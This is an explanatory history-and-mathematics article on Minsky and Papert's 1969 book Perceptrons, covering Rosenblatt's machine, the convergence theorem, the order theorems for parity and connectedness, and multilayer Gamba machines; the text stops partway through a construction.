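# Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons: how a limit of one kind of network was read as a verdict on all of them

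## What was a perceptron, and what was expected of it?

A perceptron is a simple neural network, either a machine or a program, that sorts inputs into two classes by adding up weighted evidence and learns the weights from examples. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt first described it in 1957, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems about what such devices can and cannot compute. Their proofs mostly concern networks in which only one layer of weights learns, but many people remembered the book as showing that neural networks in general could not work. Neural networks now underlie almost all of AI. The episode bears on how far the failure of one technique counts against the approach it came from. That question also comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people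 intend.

### The threshold unit

The deciding part of a perceptron is a threshold unit. It takes a set of yes-or-no features of the input, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a fixed number, the threshold, the answer is yes. Minsky and Papert use the word "predicate" for any yes-or-no question about an input X, and they call the features partial predicates and write them as φ (phi). With weights α and threshold θ, the rule for computing a predicate ψ is:

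ψ(X) = 1 if and only if Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

Their example is a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. If the places have the weights −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0, the unit correctly computes whether the seesaw will tip to the right. Each pebble adds to the sum independently of where the others lie, which makes the scheme simple but also leads to its problems.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The predicate AND ("both are 1") is easy to compute, and the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, uses a threshold of 1.5 for it. With both weights at 1, the four possible inputs give sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the last exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the same unit computes OR ("at least one is 1").

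Exclusive or, usually written XOR, is the predicate "exactly one is 1". Call the weights w₁ and w₂. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions at once:

- input (0,0), answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- input (1,0), answer yes: w₁ > θ
- input (0,1), answer yes: w₂ > θ
- input (1,1), answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, while adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions, and more training cannot change that.

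A chapter of university lecture notes, also titled *Perceptrons* (2024), proves the same thing informally using geometry. The four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, and a threshold unit is a straight line across the drawing, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For XOR, the two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Predicates for which such a line exists (or a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions) are called linearly separable. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins warned that their share of all logical functions becomes vanishingly small as the number of inputs grows.

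But the contradiction depends on which features the unit has. Suppose we add a third feature, which is on only when both inputs are 1, and give it a weight of −2. With the other weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the sums are now 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the unit computes XOR. So what a perceptron can do always depends partly on its features, and on who or what supplies them.

### Rosenblatt's machine

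In Rosenblatt's design, the features were set mostly by chance. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a "retina" of sensory points that respond to light in an all-or-nothing way. A set of association units receives signals from the retina, with each unit wired to some of the points. Some of these connections excite the unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the total reaches its threshold. The association units are the features, the φ in the formula above. The response units then weigh the signals from the association units and give the answer.

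In the version that Rosenblatt studied most closely, the connections from the retina to the association units are fixed, and training changes only the weights between the association units and the response units. Later writers call this device a single-layer perceptron because it has only one layer of trained weights, although it has three layers of units and two layers of connections. A multilayer network has more than one layer of trained weights.

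Rosenblatt made the wiring random deliberately, because he believed that the most important networks of the nervous system are largely random at birth and wanted a model that could work under the same conditions. His colleague David Block later gave a more defensive reason, which Olazaran quotes: random wiring is a worst case, so if a randomly wired net can learn, surely a carefully wired one can too.

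The laboratory built the design in hardware as the Mark I, which filled a room. It had a retina of 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units, and it stored its weights in potentiometers (adjustable resistors) turned by motors. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, reported that the machine learned the 26 letters of the alphabet when each appeared in a fixed position, and that this was about as much as it could hold. When the team tried to teach it all 26 letters in two typefaces at once, its accuracy never exceeded about 85 per cent. On a task that hard, the machine was likely to get a letter wrong if the letter was shifted from the position used in training.

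### Learning, and what the convergence theorem promises

Training a perceptron means showing it an input, comparing its answer with the right one and correcting the weights if the two differ. If it wrongly answered no, the weight of every feature that was on goes up by a fixed step, and if it wrongly answered yes, those weights go down by the same step. The threshold can be adjusted too, in the opposite direction. Each weight changes by η(t − o)φ, where η is the size of the step, t is the right answer, o is the perceptron's answer and φ is the feature's value.

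Learning OR illustrates the rule. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, corrections are made in steps of 1, and the four inputs are presented repeatedly in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The first mistake comes at (0,1), where the sum of 0 does not exceed the threshold, so the second weight rises to 1 and the threshold falls to −1. In the next round, the perceptron wrongly outputs yes for (0,0), and the threshold returns to 0. It then wrongly outputs no for (1,0), so the first weight rises to 1 and the threshold falls to −1 again. Another mistake on (0,0) returns the threshold to 0. After these four corrections, both weights are 1 and every output is correct. On XOR, the same procedure would keep making corrections forever.

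Rosenblatt published a convergence theorem for the error-correction procedure in 1960. In the wording that Olazaran reproduces, the theorem assumes that some setting of the trainable weights classifies every stimulus correctly and that each stimulus keeps recurring. The procedure will then reach such a setting in finite time and make no further corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the stimuli.

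The *Perceptrons* lecture notes give a short version of the proof that goes back to A. Novikoff in 1962. It treats the weights as an arrow that starts at length zero. Some ideal arrow of length 1 gets every example right by a margin of at least γ, and the longest input has length R. Every correction moves the weights at least γ further in the ideal direction, so after t corrections the arrow is at least tγ long. But corrections happen only after mistakes, and a mistake means that the added piece does not point even partly in the arrow's current direction. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, so after t corrections the arrow is at most R√t long. Both bounds can hold only if t ≤ R²/γ², so there can be at most R²/γ² mistakes.

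The theorem was a real achievement. Minsky later told an interviewer that he had not believed it at first and had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. It is also easy to read too much into the theorem. It guarantees that a perceptron will learn whatever its features allow it to represent, but it does not specify what they allow. Rosenblatt wrote that perceptrons of this type can learn any set of responses one might care to teach them. Minsky and Papert granted that this could hold in principle, but the stock of features would have to be astronomically large. They were also unimpressed by the word "finite", because a real machine has only so many settings and trying them all would also find a solution eventually. What matters is how much faster the learning rule finds one.

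### Why only the last layer learned

If so much depends on the features, the obvious next step is to train them as well. Rosenblatt saw this and devoted a chapter to the problem. The trainer knows what a response unit's answer should have been, but nobody knows what state an association unit in the middle of the network should have been in, except that it should have helped the network as a whole. When the final answer is wrong, there is no evident way to work out how much each association unit contributed to the error.

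All-or-nothing units can't be trained with the calculus a present-day reader would try first, which means finding how a small change in each weight affects the error and then moving the weight in the direction that reduces it. A tiny change to an early weight nearly always leaves the unit on the same side of its threshold, so the output doesn't change and the slope of the error is zero. At the threshold itself the output jumps, so there is no gradient to follow there either. Backpropagation, which later trained whole networks by passing error gradients backwards, relies on units with a smooth response.

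Rosenblatt showed by example that a deterministic rule might never succeed. His network had two sensory points, two association units and two response units, and its task required the two association units to behave differently. If all the weights start equal, both association units are always in the same state. Any deterministic rule that uses only local information must then correct them identically, so they never behave differently.

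His solution was to make the corrections random. When a response unit was wrong, the procedure corrected, with a certain probability, association units that had contributed to the error and inactive ones that might have helped. He called this a "back-propagating error correction procedure", but it has little in common with later backpropagation apart from the name and the fact that corrections move backward from the output. He proved that if a solution exists and the weights in the last layer are bounded, the procedure reaches one with probability 1, but he gave no useful limit on how long that takes.

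His colleague Carl Kesler ran simulations of telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, with mixed results. Among very small networks with 20 association units, those with 50 connections per unit did worse than those with four until their first layer was trained, and then they did better. But when the first layer changed too readily, learning became unstable and was slower than if that layer had not changed at all. Hawkins wrote in a 1961 review that nobody had found a general criterion for teaching the intermediate layers.

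### Two programmes in competition

Perceptrons belonged to a wider programme. Rosenblatt called his position "connectionist", meaning that a brain keeps what it has learned as connections between cells, with no coded record to look up. Connectionism is now the name for research that seeks intelligence in trained networks of simple units. Its rival, symbolic AI, took shape in the same years around Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They wrote programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules, for example to prove theorems or play chess, and saw the digital computer as the natural tool. Rosenblatt thought that brain models built on computer logic failed in principle.

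Symbolic AI and neural network research competed for the same researchers and money, and symbolic AI was better placed. Olazaran, drawing on the historian James Fleck, reports that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the Air Force backed the symbolic researchers heavily. ARPA alone provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres that also had the best computers. Rosenblatt's support came mainly from the Office of Naval Research. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute began work around 1960 but did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964.

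Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups took up the perceptron or something like it. Both judged the results generally disappointing, because the machines did well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the problems became harder.

### The publicity, and Rosenblatt's list of problems

Much of the ill feeling between the camps went back to July 1958, when the Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The Mark I did not exist yet, so the reporters saw a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and was correct 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the device to grow into a computer able to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". An Oklahoma newspaper ran a headline about a Frankenstein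 monster.

Rosenblatt later complained that the press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model". The complaint was only partly fair to the reporters. As Olazaran documents, the *Times* attributed to Rosenblatt himself the prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

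The demonstration was also less impressive than it looked. A simple perceptron treats two figures as alike when they cover many of the same points on the retina, regardless of their shape. It can therefore easily tell figures on the left from figures on the right. Olazaran points out that the machine would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over both sides. Rosenblatt knew about this difficulty from the start. In a 1958 announcement of the project, he called it "perceptual generalization" and named it as the main obstacle to a machine that could discover for itself that its surroundings contain squares and circles.

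In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt wrote that the main deficiencies of these perceptrons were that they generalised poorly to situations they had not been taught and could not break a complex scene into simpler parts. In other passages, which Olazaran collects, he noted that the machines needed far too many association units, learned too slowly and relied too heavily on a trainer. The closing chapter lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers efficiently.

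He expected most of the fifteen to yield to further work of a known kind. He singled out two as "the most baffling impediments". One was recognizing abstract relations, such as one figure being inside another or to the left of it. The other was figure-ground separation, or picking out a figure as a single thing distinct from its background, on which he admitted that researchers had made little progress. Seven years later, a simpler version of that second problem, deciding whether the black points on a retina all form one piece, was at the centre of Minsky and Papert's proofs.

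## What did the 1969 theorems prove?

The main theorems in *Perceptrons* concern what a perceptron can represent with the best possible weights, so training plays no part in them. For each predicate, the question is how much of the retina the features must take as input before any set of weights can compute it. Minsky and Papert had already published many of the proofs in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), where they noted that they had found nothing in the large perceptron literature on what such a device can represent.

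### Order

Asking what a perceptron can compute is only meaningful if its features are limited in some way. Suppose one of the features φ is itself the predicate "the figure is connected". A perceptron can then compute connectedness perfectly by giving that feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0, but only because the feature already computes it.

Minsky and Papert wanted features that are easy to compute, but admitted that they had no satisfactory general measure of "easy". They mostly settled for counting the retina points on which a feature's value depends. The set of these points is called the feature's support. The order of a predicate ψ is the smallest number k such that features with supports of at most k points each can be combined, with some choice of weights and threshold, to compute ψ correctly for every figure.

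This definition puts few limits on the perceptron. It may have any number of features, each feature may be any yes-or-no function of its k points, and those points may lie anywhere on the retina. Rosenblatt's randomly wired machines fit the definition, where k is the largest number of retina points wired to any one association unit.

AND and OR have order 1. XOR has order 2 because it needs the extra feature "both points are black". That feature is a mask, Minsky and Papert's term for a feature that is on exactly when every point in some set is black. If x₁ and x₂ represent the two points, each equal to 1 for black and 0 for white, the mask for the pair is the product x₁x₂.

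Any yes-or-no function of k points can be written as a weighted sum of masks on those points, because 1 − x is 1 exactly when a point is white. For instance, "exactly one of two points is black" is x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂, which multiplies out to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A predicate of order k can therefore be computed using only masks of at most k points, so a question about all possible features becomes a question about polynomials.

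### Averaging over symmetries

Many predicates keep the same value under some rearrangement of the retina's points. Parity doesn't change however one shuffles the points, and a triangle remains a triangle when it slides sideways. The group invariance theorem, the book's main tool, uses this invariance to simplify the weights.

The theorem concerns a finite group of rearrangements, meaning a collection that contains the reverse of each member and the result of doing any two in succession. It applies when no rearrangement in the group changes the predicate's value and each one turns every available feature into an available feature. In that case, if a perceptron can compute the predicate, it can do so with equal weights on all features that the rearrangements turn into one another.

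The proof averages the weights within each class of features. Suppose the right answer for a figure X is yes, so that its weighted sum exceeds θ. The right answer for every rearranged version of X is also yes, so those sums exceed θ too, and so does the average of them all. Evaluating a feature on a rearranged figure is the same as evaluating a rearranged feature on the original figure, so this average equals the sum for X with each feature's weight replaced by the mean weight of its class. If the right answer for X is no, every sum is at most θ, and so is the average. The averaged weights therefore give the right answer for every figure.

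With two points, for example, the weights 1 and 3 with a threshold of 0.5 compute OR. Since OR treats its two inputs alike, the swapped weights 3 and 1 also compute it, and so do the averaged weights 2 and 2.

Suppose an order-1 predicate must not depend on where the figure lies on the retina. Sliding the figure can move any point to any other, so by the theorem all the weights can be equal, and the sum is then a multiple of the number of black points. The perceptron can therefore only compare the figure's area with a fixed number.

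An order-2 perceptron that ignores a figure's position can use only the figure's area and the number of pairs of black points at each distance and direction from each other. Rotating the figure 180 degrees leaves these numbers unchanged, so no such perceptron can tell "p" from "d" in a typeface where one is an exact 180-degree rotation of the other.

On an ordinary square retina, sliding a figure can push part of it off the edge, so the slides don't form a group. Where they needed a group, Minsky and Papert assumed that opposite edges of the retina join up, as on the surface of a doughnut.

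### Parity

The clearest application is parity, which is whether an odd number of points is black. Suppose a perceptron computes parity on a retina of n points, using masks of at most K points. Shuffling the points never changes the parity, and shuffling can turn any mask into any other mask of the same size. By the theorem, all masks of the same size can therefore have the same weight.

The weighted sum then depends only on m, the number of black points. A mask of j points is on when all j are black, so the number of j-point masks that are on is the number of ways to choose j points from m, which is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!. This is a polynomial of degree j in m, so the weighted sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most K.

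As m runs from 0 to n, the sum must be below the threshold at 0, above it at 1, below it at 2 and so on, so it crosses the threshold n times. (There are only finitely many figures, so we can place the threshold strictly between the "yes" sums and the "no" sums.) A polynomial of degree K can cross a fixed level at most K times, so K must be at least n, which means that at least one feature must depend on every point of the retina.

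With three points, this perceptron does the job:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

The one-point masks have weight 1, the two-point masks −2 and the three-point mask 4. For zero, one, two and three black points the sums are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 works. The same pattern holds for larger retinas, where a mask of j points gets a weight of size 2^(j−1) and the sign alternates as j increases.

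### What the weights cost

No choice of weights can avoid this doubling if the features are masks and the "yes" sums exceed the "no" sums by at least 1. In the three-point case, if we add up the perceptron's sums for the four figures with an odd number of black points and subtract its sums for the four with an even number, every smaller mask cancels out and only the weight of the triple remains. That weight is at least 4, because we have subtracted four "no" sums from four "yes" sums. For a mask of j points, the same calculation covers the 2^j figures that can be made from those points. Half of them have an odd number of black points, so the weight has a size of at least 2^(j−1). No weight can therefore be zero, and the perceptron needs every mask. On 20 points that means more than a million features.

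This makes learning extremely slow. If a perceptron starts with its weights and threshold at 0 and corrects them in steps of 1, all its sums are whole numbers, so the gap of 1 is automatic. The mask that covers the whole retina is on for only one figure, the all-black one, so its weight changes only when the machine gets that figure wrong, and by one step each time. On 20 points, the machine has to make at least 524,288 mistakes on the all-black figure alone. On 400 points, the size of the Mark I's retina, the number is about 10^120. The convergence theorem still applies, so learning does end after a finite number of corrections.

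Storing the learned weights for parity also takes a lot of space. Minsky and Papert calculated that if every weight gets the same amount of room, each needs about n bits, so the 2^n weights need about n × 2^n bits in total. Listing all the figures with an even number of black points, at n bits each, would take half the space.

Minsky and Papert added that parity is not exceptional in this respect. There are so many predicates on n points that an average one takes 2^n bits to specify under any scheme. Parity is awkward for the perceptron because it has a very short description in other terms. A program that goes through the points one at a time needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the count so far is odd or even.

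Minsky and Papert concluded that, for some predicates on a retina of more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device like those in the Mark I could store the necessary range of weights. In such cases, a proof that suitable weights exist has little practical use.

### Connectedness

Connectedness mattered more than parity. Parity is mainly of mathematical interest, and nobody had built a perceptron to count points, but connectedness is a simple visual property, close to Rosenblatt's figure-ground problem.

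The shortest proof limits features by diameter, so that each one depends on only a small window of the retina. Within that window, a feature can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof uses four figures, each made of three long parallel bars, one above another. At the left end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another link does the same at the right end. If one link goes up and the other goes down, all three bars are connected. If both go up, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the top bar is disconnected.

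Make the bars so long that no window takes in both ends. Let s be the perceptron's sum when both links go up. Switching the left link to the bottom bar changes the sum by some amount a, and switching the right link changes it by some amount b. Because no feature sees both ends, switching both changes it by exactly a + b. The perceptron must then satisfy four conditions:

- both links up, disconnected: s ≤ θ
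- left link down, connected: s + a > θ
- right link down, connected: s + b > θ
- both links down, disconnected: s + a + b ≤ θ

The first two conditions require a to be positive. Since s + b already exceeds θ, adding a keeps the sum above θ, so the fourth condition fails. The same contradiction rules out XOR, with the two inputs in place of the two ends of the figure.

Limiting the diameter is a harsh restriction, though. A perceptron with small windows cannot even recognise a figure that consists of exactly one black point, for the same reason as before: two distant points each add their own evidence, and no feature covers both. An order-2 perceptron can do it easily, because its features may cover two points on opposite sides of the retina. So the result about diameter leaves open whether a perceptron can recognise connectedness when its features can cover scattered points.

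No perceptron of fixed order can tell whether a figure is connected once the grid is large enough. The proof uses a simpler predicate, which is true when each of m separate boxes of points contains at least one black point. The one-in-a-box theorem states that if each box has 4m² points, this predicate has order at least m. With ten boxes of 400 points each, 4,000 points in all, some feature has to look at ten points or more.

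Shuffling the points within each box never changes the answer, so by the invariance theorem the weighted sum can be written as a polynomial of degree at most K in x₁, …, x_m, the numbers of black points in the boxes. It must exceed the threshold exactly when none of these numbers is zero. Suppose x_i = (t − (2i − 1))², where t runs through 0, 1, 2, …, 2m. No x_i exceeds 4m², so the boxes have room for that many black points. When t is odd, exactly one box is empty and the answer is no, and when t is even, no box is empty and the answer is yes. As a polynomial in t, the sum has degree at most 2K, and it must cross the threshold 2m times, so K is at least m.

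The result about boxes extends to connectedness through a figure made of 2m + 1 horizontal rows of 4m² squares each. Every square in the odd-numbered rows is black, and the even-numbered rows between them are the boxes. A black square in an even row connects the black rows above and below it, so the figure is in one piece exactly when every even row contains at least one black square. A perceptron that could recognise connectedness could therefore solve the box problem, so it needs order at least m. For m = 10, the figure has 21 rows of 400 squares, or 8,400 squares. Because larger retinas allow larger values of m, the order of connectedness has no upper limit.

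An order-2 perceptron fails even when there are only three even rows of four squares each. By the invariance theorem, it can use only three numbers: how many of these squares are black, how many pairs of black squares share a row, and how many pairs lie in different rows. If the three rows contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, the numbers are 6, 6 and 9. If they contain 3, 3 and 0, the numbers are the same. The perceptron must therefore give both figures the same answer, although the first is connected and the second is not.

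The bound, order 10 on thousands of points, was weak because it grows only as the cube root of the number of points. Minsky and Papert improved it to the square root before the 1967 paper went to print. They also found that on a retina whose opposite edges join up, the order grows in direct proportion to the number of points. On a 100 by 100 retina of that kind, some features must each depend on many hundreds of points, so they can hardly be called "local".

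A stronger theorem in the book, due to Michael Paterson, covers every property that survives stretching and bending. If such a property has bounded order as the retina grows, it can depend only on the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, except when the retina is blank. This difference is 1 for a solid disc and also for a solid disc beside a ring, which together have two pieces and one hole. A perceptron of bounded order therefore can't use a property of this kind to tell the two figures apart.

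Yet an ordinary computer can easily test whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert gave a program that scans the retina in order and, whenever it enters the figure from outside, traces the boundary it has just crossed. If the trace returns to its starting point without meeting any point that comes earlier in the scan, the program has found a second piece. The program has to store only two positions on the retina, so it needs a little over 40 bits of memory for reasonably regular figures on a retina of 1,024 by 1,024 points. Minsky and Papert took this contrast as a sign that connectedness is serial by nature, meaning that each step depends on what earlier steps have found, and so a single tally of independent tests can't replace the process. This was their interpretation, since the theorems themselves prove only that one particular kind of tally fails.

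### Combining two easy predicates

A predicate can be difficult even when it only combines two easy ones. If the retina is divided into left and right halves, the predicates "more than half of the left side is black" and "more than half of the right side is black" each have order 1, because they only count points. But the order of "both sides are more than half black" grows without limit as the retina grows, and so does the order of "at least one side is more than half black".

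This is the AND/OR theorem, although Minsky and Papert used a different example, asking whether each of two regions contained more black points than a third. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, noticed a gap in the book's argument. The argument produced one pair of predicates whose AND has high order, and a similar argument produced a pair whose OR has high order, but the book did not show that a single pair could do both. Bruce and Easdown repaired the proof with the half-black predicates and extended it to any number of regions, joined one after another by any mixture of ANDs and ORs.

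To see why AND can require an ever higher order as the retina grows, let u be the number of black points on the left minus half the points on that side, and let v be the same for the right. Averaging within each side turns the perceptron's sum, less its threshold, into a polynomial in u and v. It must be positive when u and v are both positive, and zero or negative otherwise. Suppose polynomials of some fixed degree could do this on ever larger retinas. A limiting argument would then give a single polynomial, not identically zero, that never has the wrong sign for any whole numbers u and v. For a typical positive v, this polynomial must go from negative to positive as u runs from far below zero to far above it, so its highest power of u must be odd. For a typical negative v, it can't be positive at either end, so that same power must also be even, which is impossible.

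Exclusive or, the textbook example of what a perceptron cannot do, behaves much better as a way of joining predicates. If two predicates have orders p and q, then "exactly one of them is true" has order at most p + q, and so does "both have the same truth value". To build the second of these, subtract each threshold from its own sum, multiply the two results together and check whether the product is positive. (If a sum happens to equal its threshold, nudge the threshold slightly first.)

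Even if two parts of a task are each easy for a single layer, the whole may not be, so simple recognisers cannot always be combined into a complicated one within that layer. A second layer removes this particular obstacle, because one more threshold unit can take the two answers as inputs and compute their AND.

### What perceptrons can compute

The theory also had some pleasant surprises for the perceptron. Recognising figures with exactly M black points takes only order 2. If m is the number of black points, we want the answer yes only when (m − M)² is less than 1. Squaring m calls for nothing beyond single points and pairs, because m² equals m plus twice the number of pairs of black points. The rule becomes

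(2M − 1) × (black points) − 2 × (black pairs) ≥ M²

and it doesn't involve the size of the retina at all.

Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is convex if, whenever two points belong to it, the point midway between them does too. A perceptron can therefore test for convexity with one feature for each pair of points, which is on when both are black and their midpoint is white. It answers yes if no feature is on. Convexity is a property of the whole figure, as connectedness is, but three points are enough to prove that a figure is not convex, while no small set of points can prove that a large one is disconnected.

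Solid rectangles with sides parallel to the grid also have order 3, as do hollow squares, though this is less obvious. Recognising the outline of a complete circle takes order 4 at most, because any three points determine a circle and a fourth can be used to check for a gap. Even perceptrons with small windows can recognise triangles by counting corners and rejecting any figure with another kind of irregularity, such as a loose line end.

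Minsky and Papert warned against reading much practical value into these results, and thought that low-order recognition often had the character of a "trick". The number of features grows as a power of the number of points. On a 100 by 100 retina, the convexity test needs one feature for every pair of points, or about 50 million. The thresholds are also so sharp that a single stray white point inside a solid square changes the answer to no. A slight change in the definition of the pattern can also make the method fail completely.

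### Symmetry and twins

Minsky and Papert's intuition about order was not always reliable. In the 1967 paper, they listed some further predicates that "almost certainly have unbounded orders". One was symmetry, meaning that the figure is its own mirror image about some line, and another was "twins", meaning that it consists of two separate congruent parts. They knew that symmetry about a line chosen in advance has only order 2. For each pair of mirror-image points x and y, the expression x + y − 2xy is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the perceptron adds up the mismatches. The difficulty seemed to be not knowing where the mirror line is.

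By 1969 Minsky and Papert had found a way around that difficulty, which they called stratification and described in chapter 7 of the book. On a single row of points, a symmetric figure's mirror line must lie halfway between its leftmost and rightmost black points. The method therefore assigns every pair of points in the row an order-2 mismatch test for the line halfway between them. Each test counts only when both points in its pair are black, and its result is multiplied by a weight that increases steeply with the distance between them. If the weights increase steeply enough, the test for the outermost black points, which uses the only possible mirror line, outweighs all the others together. Each term involves two points for the pair and at most two for the test, so symmetry on a row has order at most 4, however long the row is. The method also works in the plane if the mirror line must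 be vertical.

The same method solves a restricted form of the twins problem, in which one figure lies in the left half of a row, another lies in the right half, and the task is to decide whether the second is a shifted copy of the first. The leftmost black points of the two halves determine the shift, and a steeply graded weight can again pick out the right pair. The order is again at most 4. These constructions don't cover mirror lines at every angle or twins rotated relative to each other, but they undermine the reasoning behind the conjecture.

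The low order requires very large weights. Each weight must exceed the most that all the narrower pairs could contribute together, and that total increases with the length of the row, so weights chosen this way grow faster than exponentially. A predicate can therefore have low order and still be infeasible for any machine that has to store its weights or learn them step by step.

### The premises

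The theorems that give a predicate high or unbounded order, or put it beyond small windows, all depend on the same conditions:

- The features are fixed, and each can see only part of the retina. The limit is either on the number of points or on the diameter of the window.
- The machine adds up the weighted features once and compares the total with a threshold. No such decision serves as an input to another.
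- The machine must be right about every figure that the retina can display. A perceptron that recognised 99 per cent of connected figures would not contradict any of the theorems.
- The weights may be any real numbers, and it makes no difference how the machine arrives at them. A better learning rule therefore cannot help.
- "Unbounded order" describes what happens as the retina grows. On any particular retina, every predicate has a finite order, which is at most the number of points.

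The bound on the size of parity's weights also depends on the features being masks. If each feature is instead a threshold unit that sees the whole retina, as in the machines built by the physicist Augusto Gamba, n features are enough to compute parity on n points. Minsky and Papert gave that construction themselves, and suspected that some of their results "might not survive minor relaxations of the definitions".

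## What did the book say about networks with several trained layers?

Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks briefly, mostly in the last chapter of their book, and proved little about them. In the book and two shorter texts from the same years, they offered only two easy theorems, a conjecture about connectedness and a judgment they called intuitive.

### What was already known

By 1969 it was no longer an open question whether networks of threshold units could compute things that a single unit cannot. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had settled it in 1943. They showed, as Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, recounts, that networks of simple on-off units with an unlimited memory can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can. (A universal Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose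 computer.)

Two layers of threshold units are enough to answer any yes-or-no question about a figure on a finite retina. Each figure for which the answer is yes gets its own hidden unit, between the input and the output. That unit gives a weight of 1 to every point that is black in its figure and −1 to every point that is white. Its threshold is the number of black points minus one half, so only that exact figure makes it fire. The output unit answers yes if any hidden unit fires. XOR takes two hidden units, one for each of its "yes" inputs.

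This recipe works for every predicate, but it can require a huge number of hidden units. Parity on 20 points would take 524,288, one for each figure with an odd number of black points. So the open questions were how few units would suffice for a task and how to train them.

Minsky and Papert knew that a universal computer could be built entirely out of threshold units. They said so in the last chapter of *Perceptrons*, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They called the fact trivial and added that it does not reduce the theory of computation to the theory of perceptrons. Minsky had also built a learning network, the SNARC, with Dean Edmonds in 1951.

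### Parity with twenty hidden units

The one multilayer design that they examined is the Gamba machine, whose features may each depend on the whole retina but must be threshold units themselves. If x_i is 1 when point i is black, the machine works like this:

- hidden unit j fires if and only if Σ_i α_ij x_i > θ_j
- the machine answers yes if and only if the sum of β_j over the hidden units that fire exceeds θ

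This definition doesn't specify how the weights are set. Gamba's machines used random masks in the first layer. If training sets the weights in both layers, the result is the simplest kind of multilayer network.

To compute parity, hidden unit k fires when at least k points are black, using a weight of 1 on every point and a threshold of k − ½. The output unit gives the hidden units weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and has a threshold of ½. If seven points are black, the first seven hidden units fire and the rest stay off, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the answer is yes. An eighth black point switches on one more unit, with weight −1, and the sum drops to 0.

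On 20 points, this machine has 20 hidden units and 420 weights, all of them 1 or −1, whereas a single layer needs more than a million masks and some very large weights. The theorem about parity's order still holds, since it requires only that some feature depend on every point, and here they all do. But each feature is a simple count, and a second threshold unit can combine the counts using a few small weights.

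The construction comes from the 1967 paper, in which Minsky and Papert gave a formula for any function of the number of black points. Unit k gets a weight equal to the change in the function as the count goes from k − 1 to k. The same 20 hidden units could therefore decide whether the number of black points is prime. Minsky and Papert also noted that a Gamba machine can easily handle the AND/OR examples that a single layer of bounded order cannot compute.

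### Connectedness, and a remark in 1971

Minsky and Papert expected no such saving for connectedness. In their 1967 paper, they claimed that a Gamba machine would need exponentially many hidden units, nearly as many as there are simple closed curves on the retina.

Closed curves matter because a figure is disconnected exactly when some closed curve through white points has black points both inside and outside it. (The surroundings of the retina count as white.) A parallel machine could check all the curves at once. Each threshold unit can check one curve and one pair of points, one inside the curve and one outside. It gives those two points a weight of 1 and every point on the curve a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1.5. If none of these units fires, the figure is connected. But even without diagonal steps, a grid of 4 by 4 points has 213 closed curves, and a grid of 6 by 6 has more than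 a million.

This shows that a huge number of hidden units is enough. Minsky and Papert conjectured in the book that no cleverer arrangement could work with far fewer, but showing that would take a separate proof, which they evidently didn't have.

Minsky and Papert returned to the subject in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), written for Project MAC, a computing research programme at MIT. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about what Gamba machines can compute, but they believed such a machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". Roughly, they thought it might recognise some relations between the points of a picture but could do little with relations between those relations. They took their inability to analyse these machines as a sign of how undeveloped the theory of computation still was.

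Taken literally, this belief conflicts with their 1967 result. Parity has the highest order that any predicate can have, and a Gamba machine computes it with one hidden unit per point. Perhaps they were thinking of geometrical properties and regarded parity as a special case because it depends only on a count. But the passage makes no such exception, and a reader at a funding agency who had not seen the 1967 paper could hardly have inferred it.

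The conjecture about connectedness also concerns machines with only two layers of threshold units. A deeper network can do the job by spreading a mark through the figure:

1. The first layer marks the first black point in scanning order. The unit for each point gives that point a weight of 1 and all earlier points −1, with a threshold of 0.
2. Each later layer marks every black point that is already marked or has a marked neighbour. The unit for a point gives a weight of 5 to the point's own blackness and 1 to each of the five marks (its own and those of its four neighbours), with a threshold of 5.
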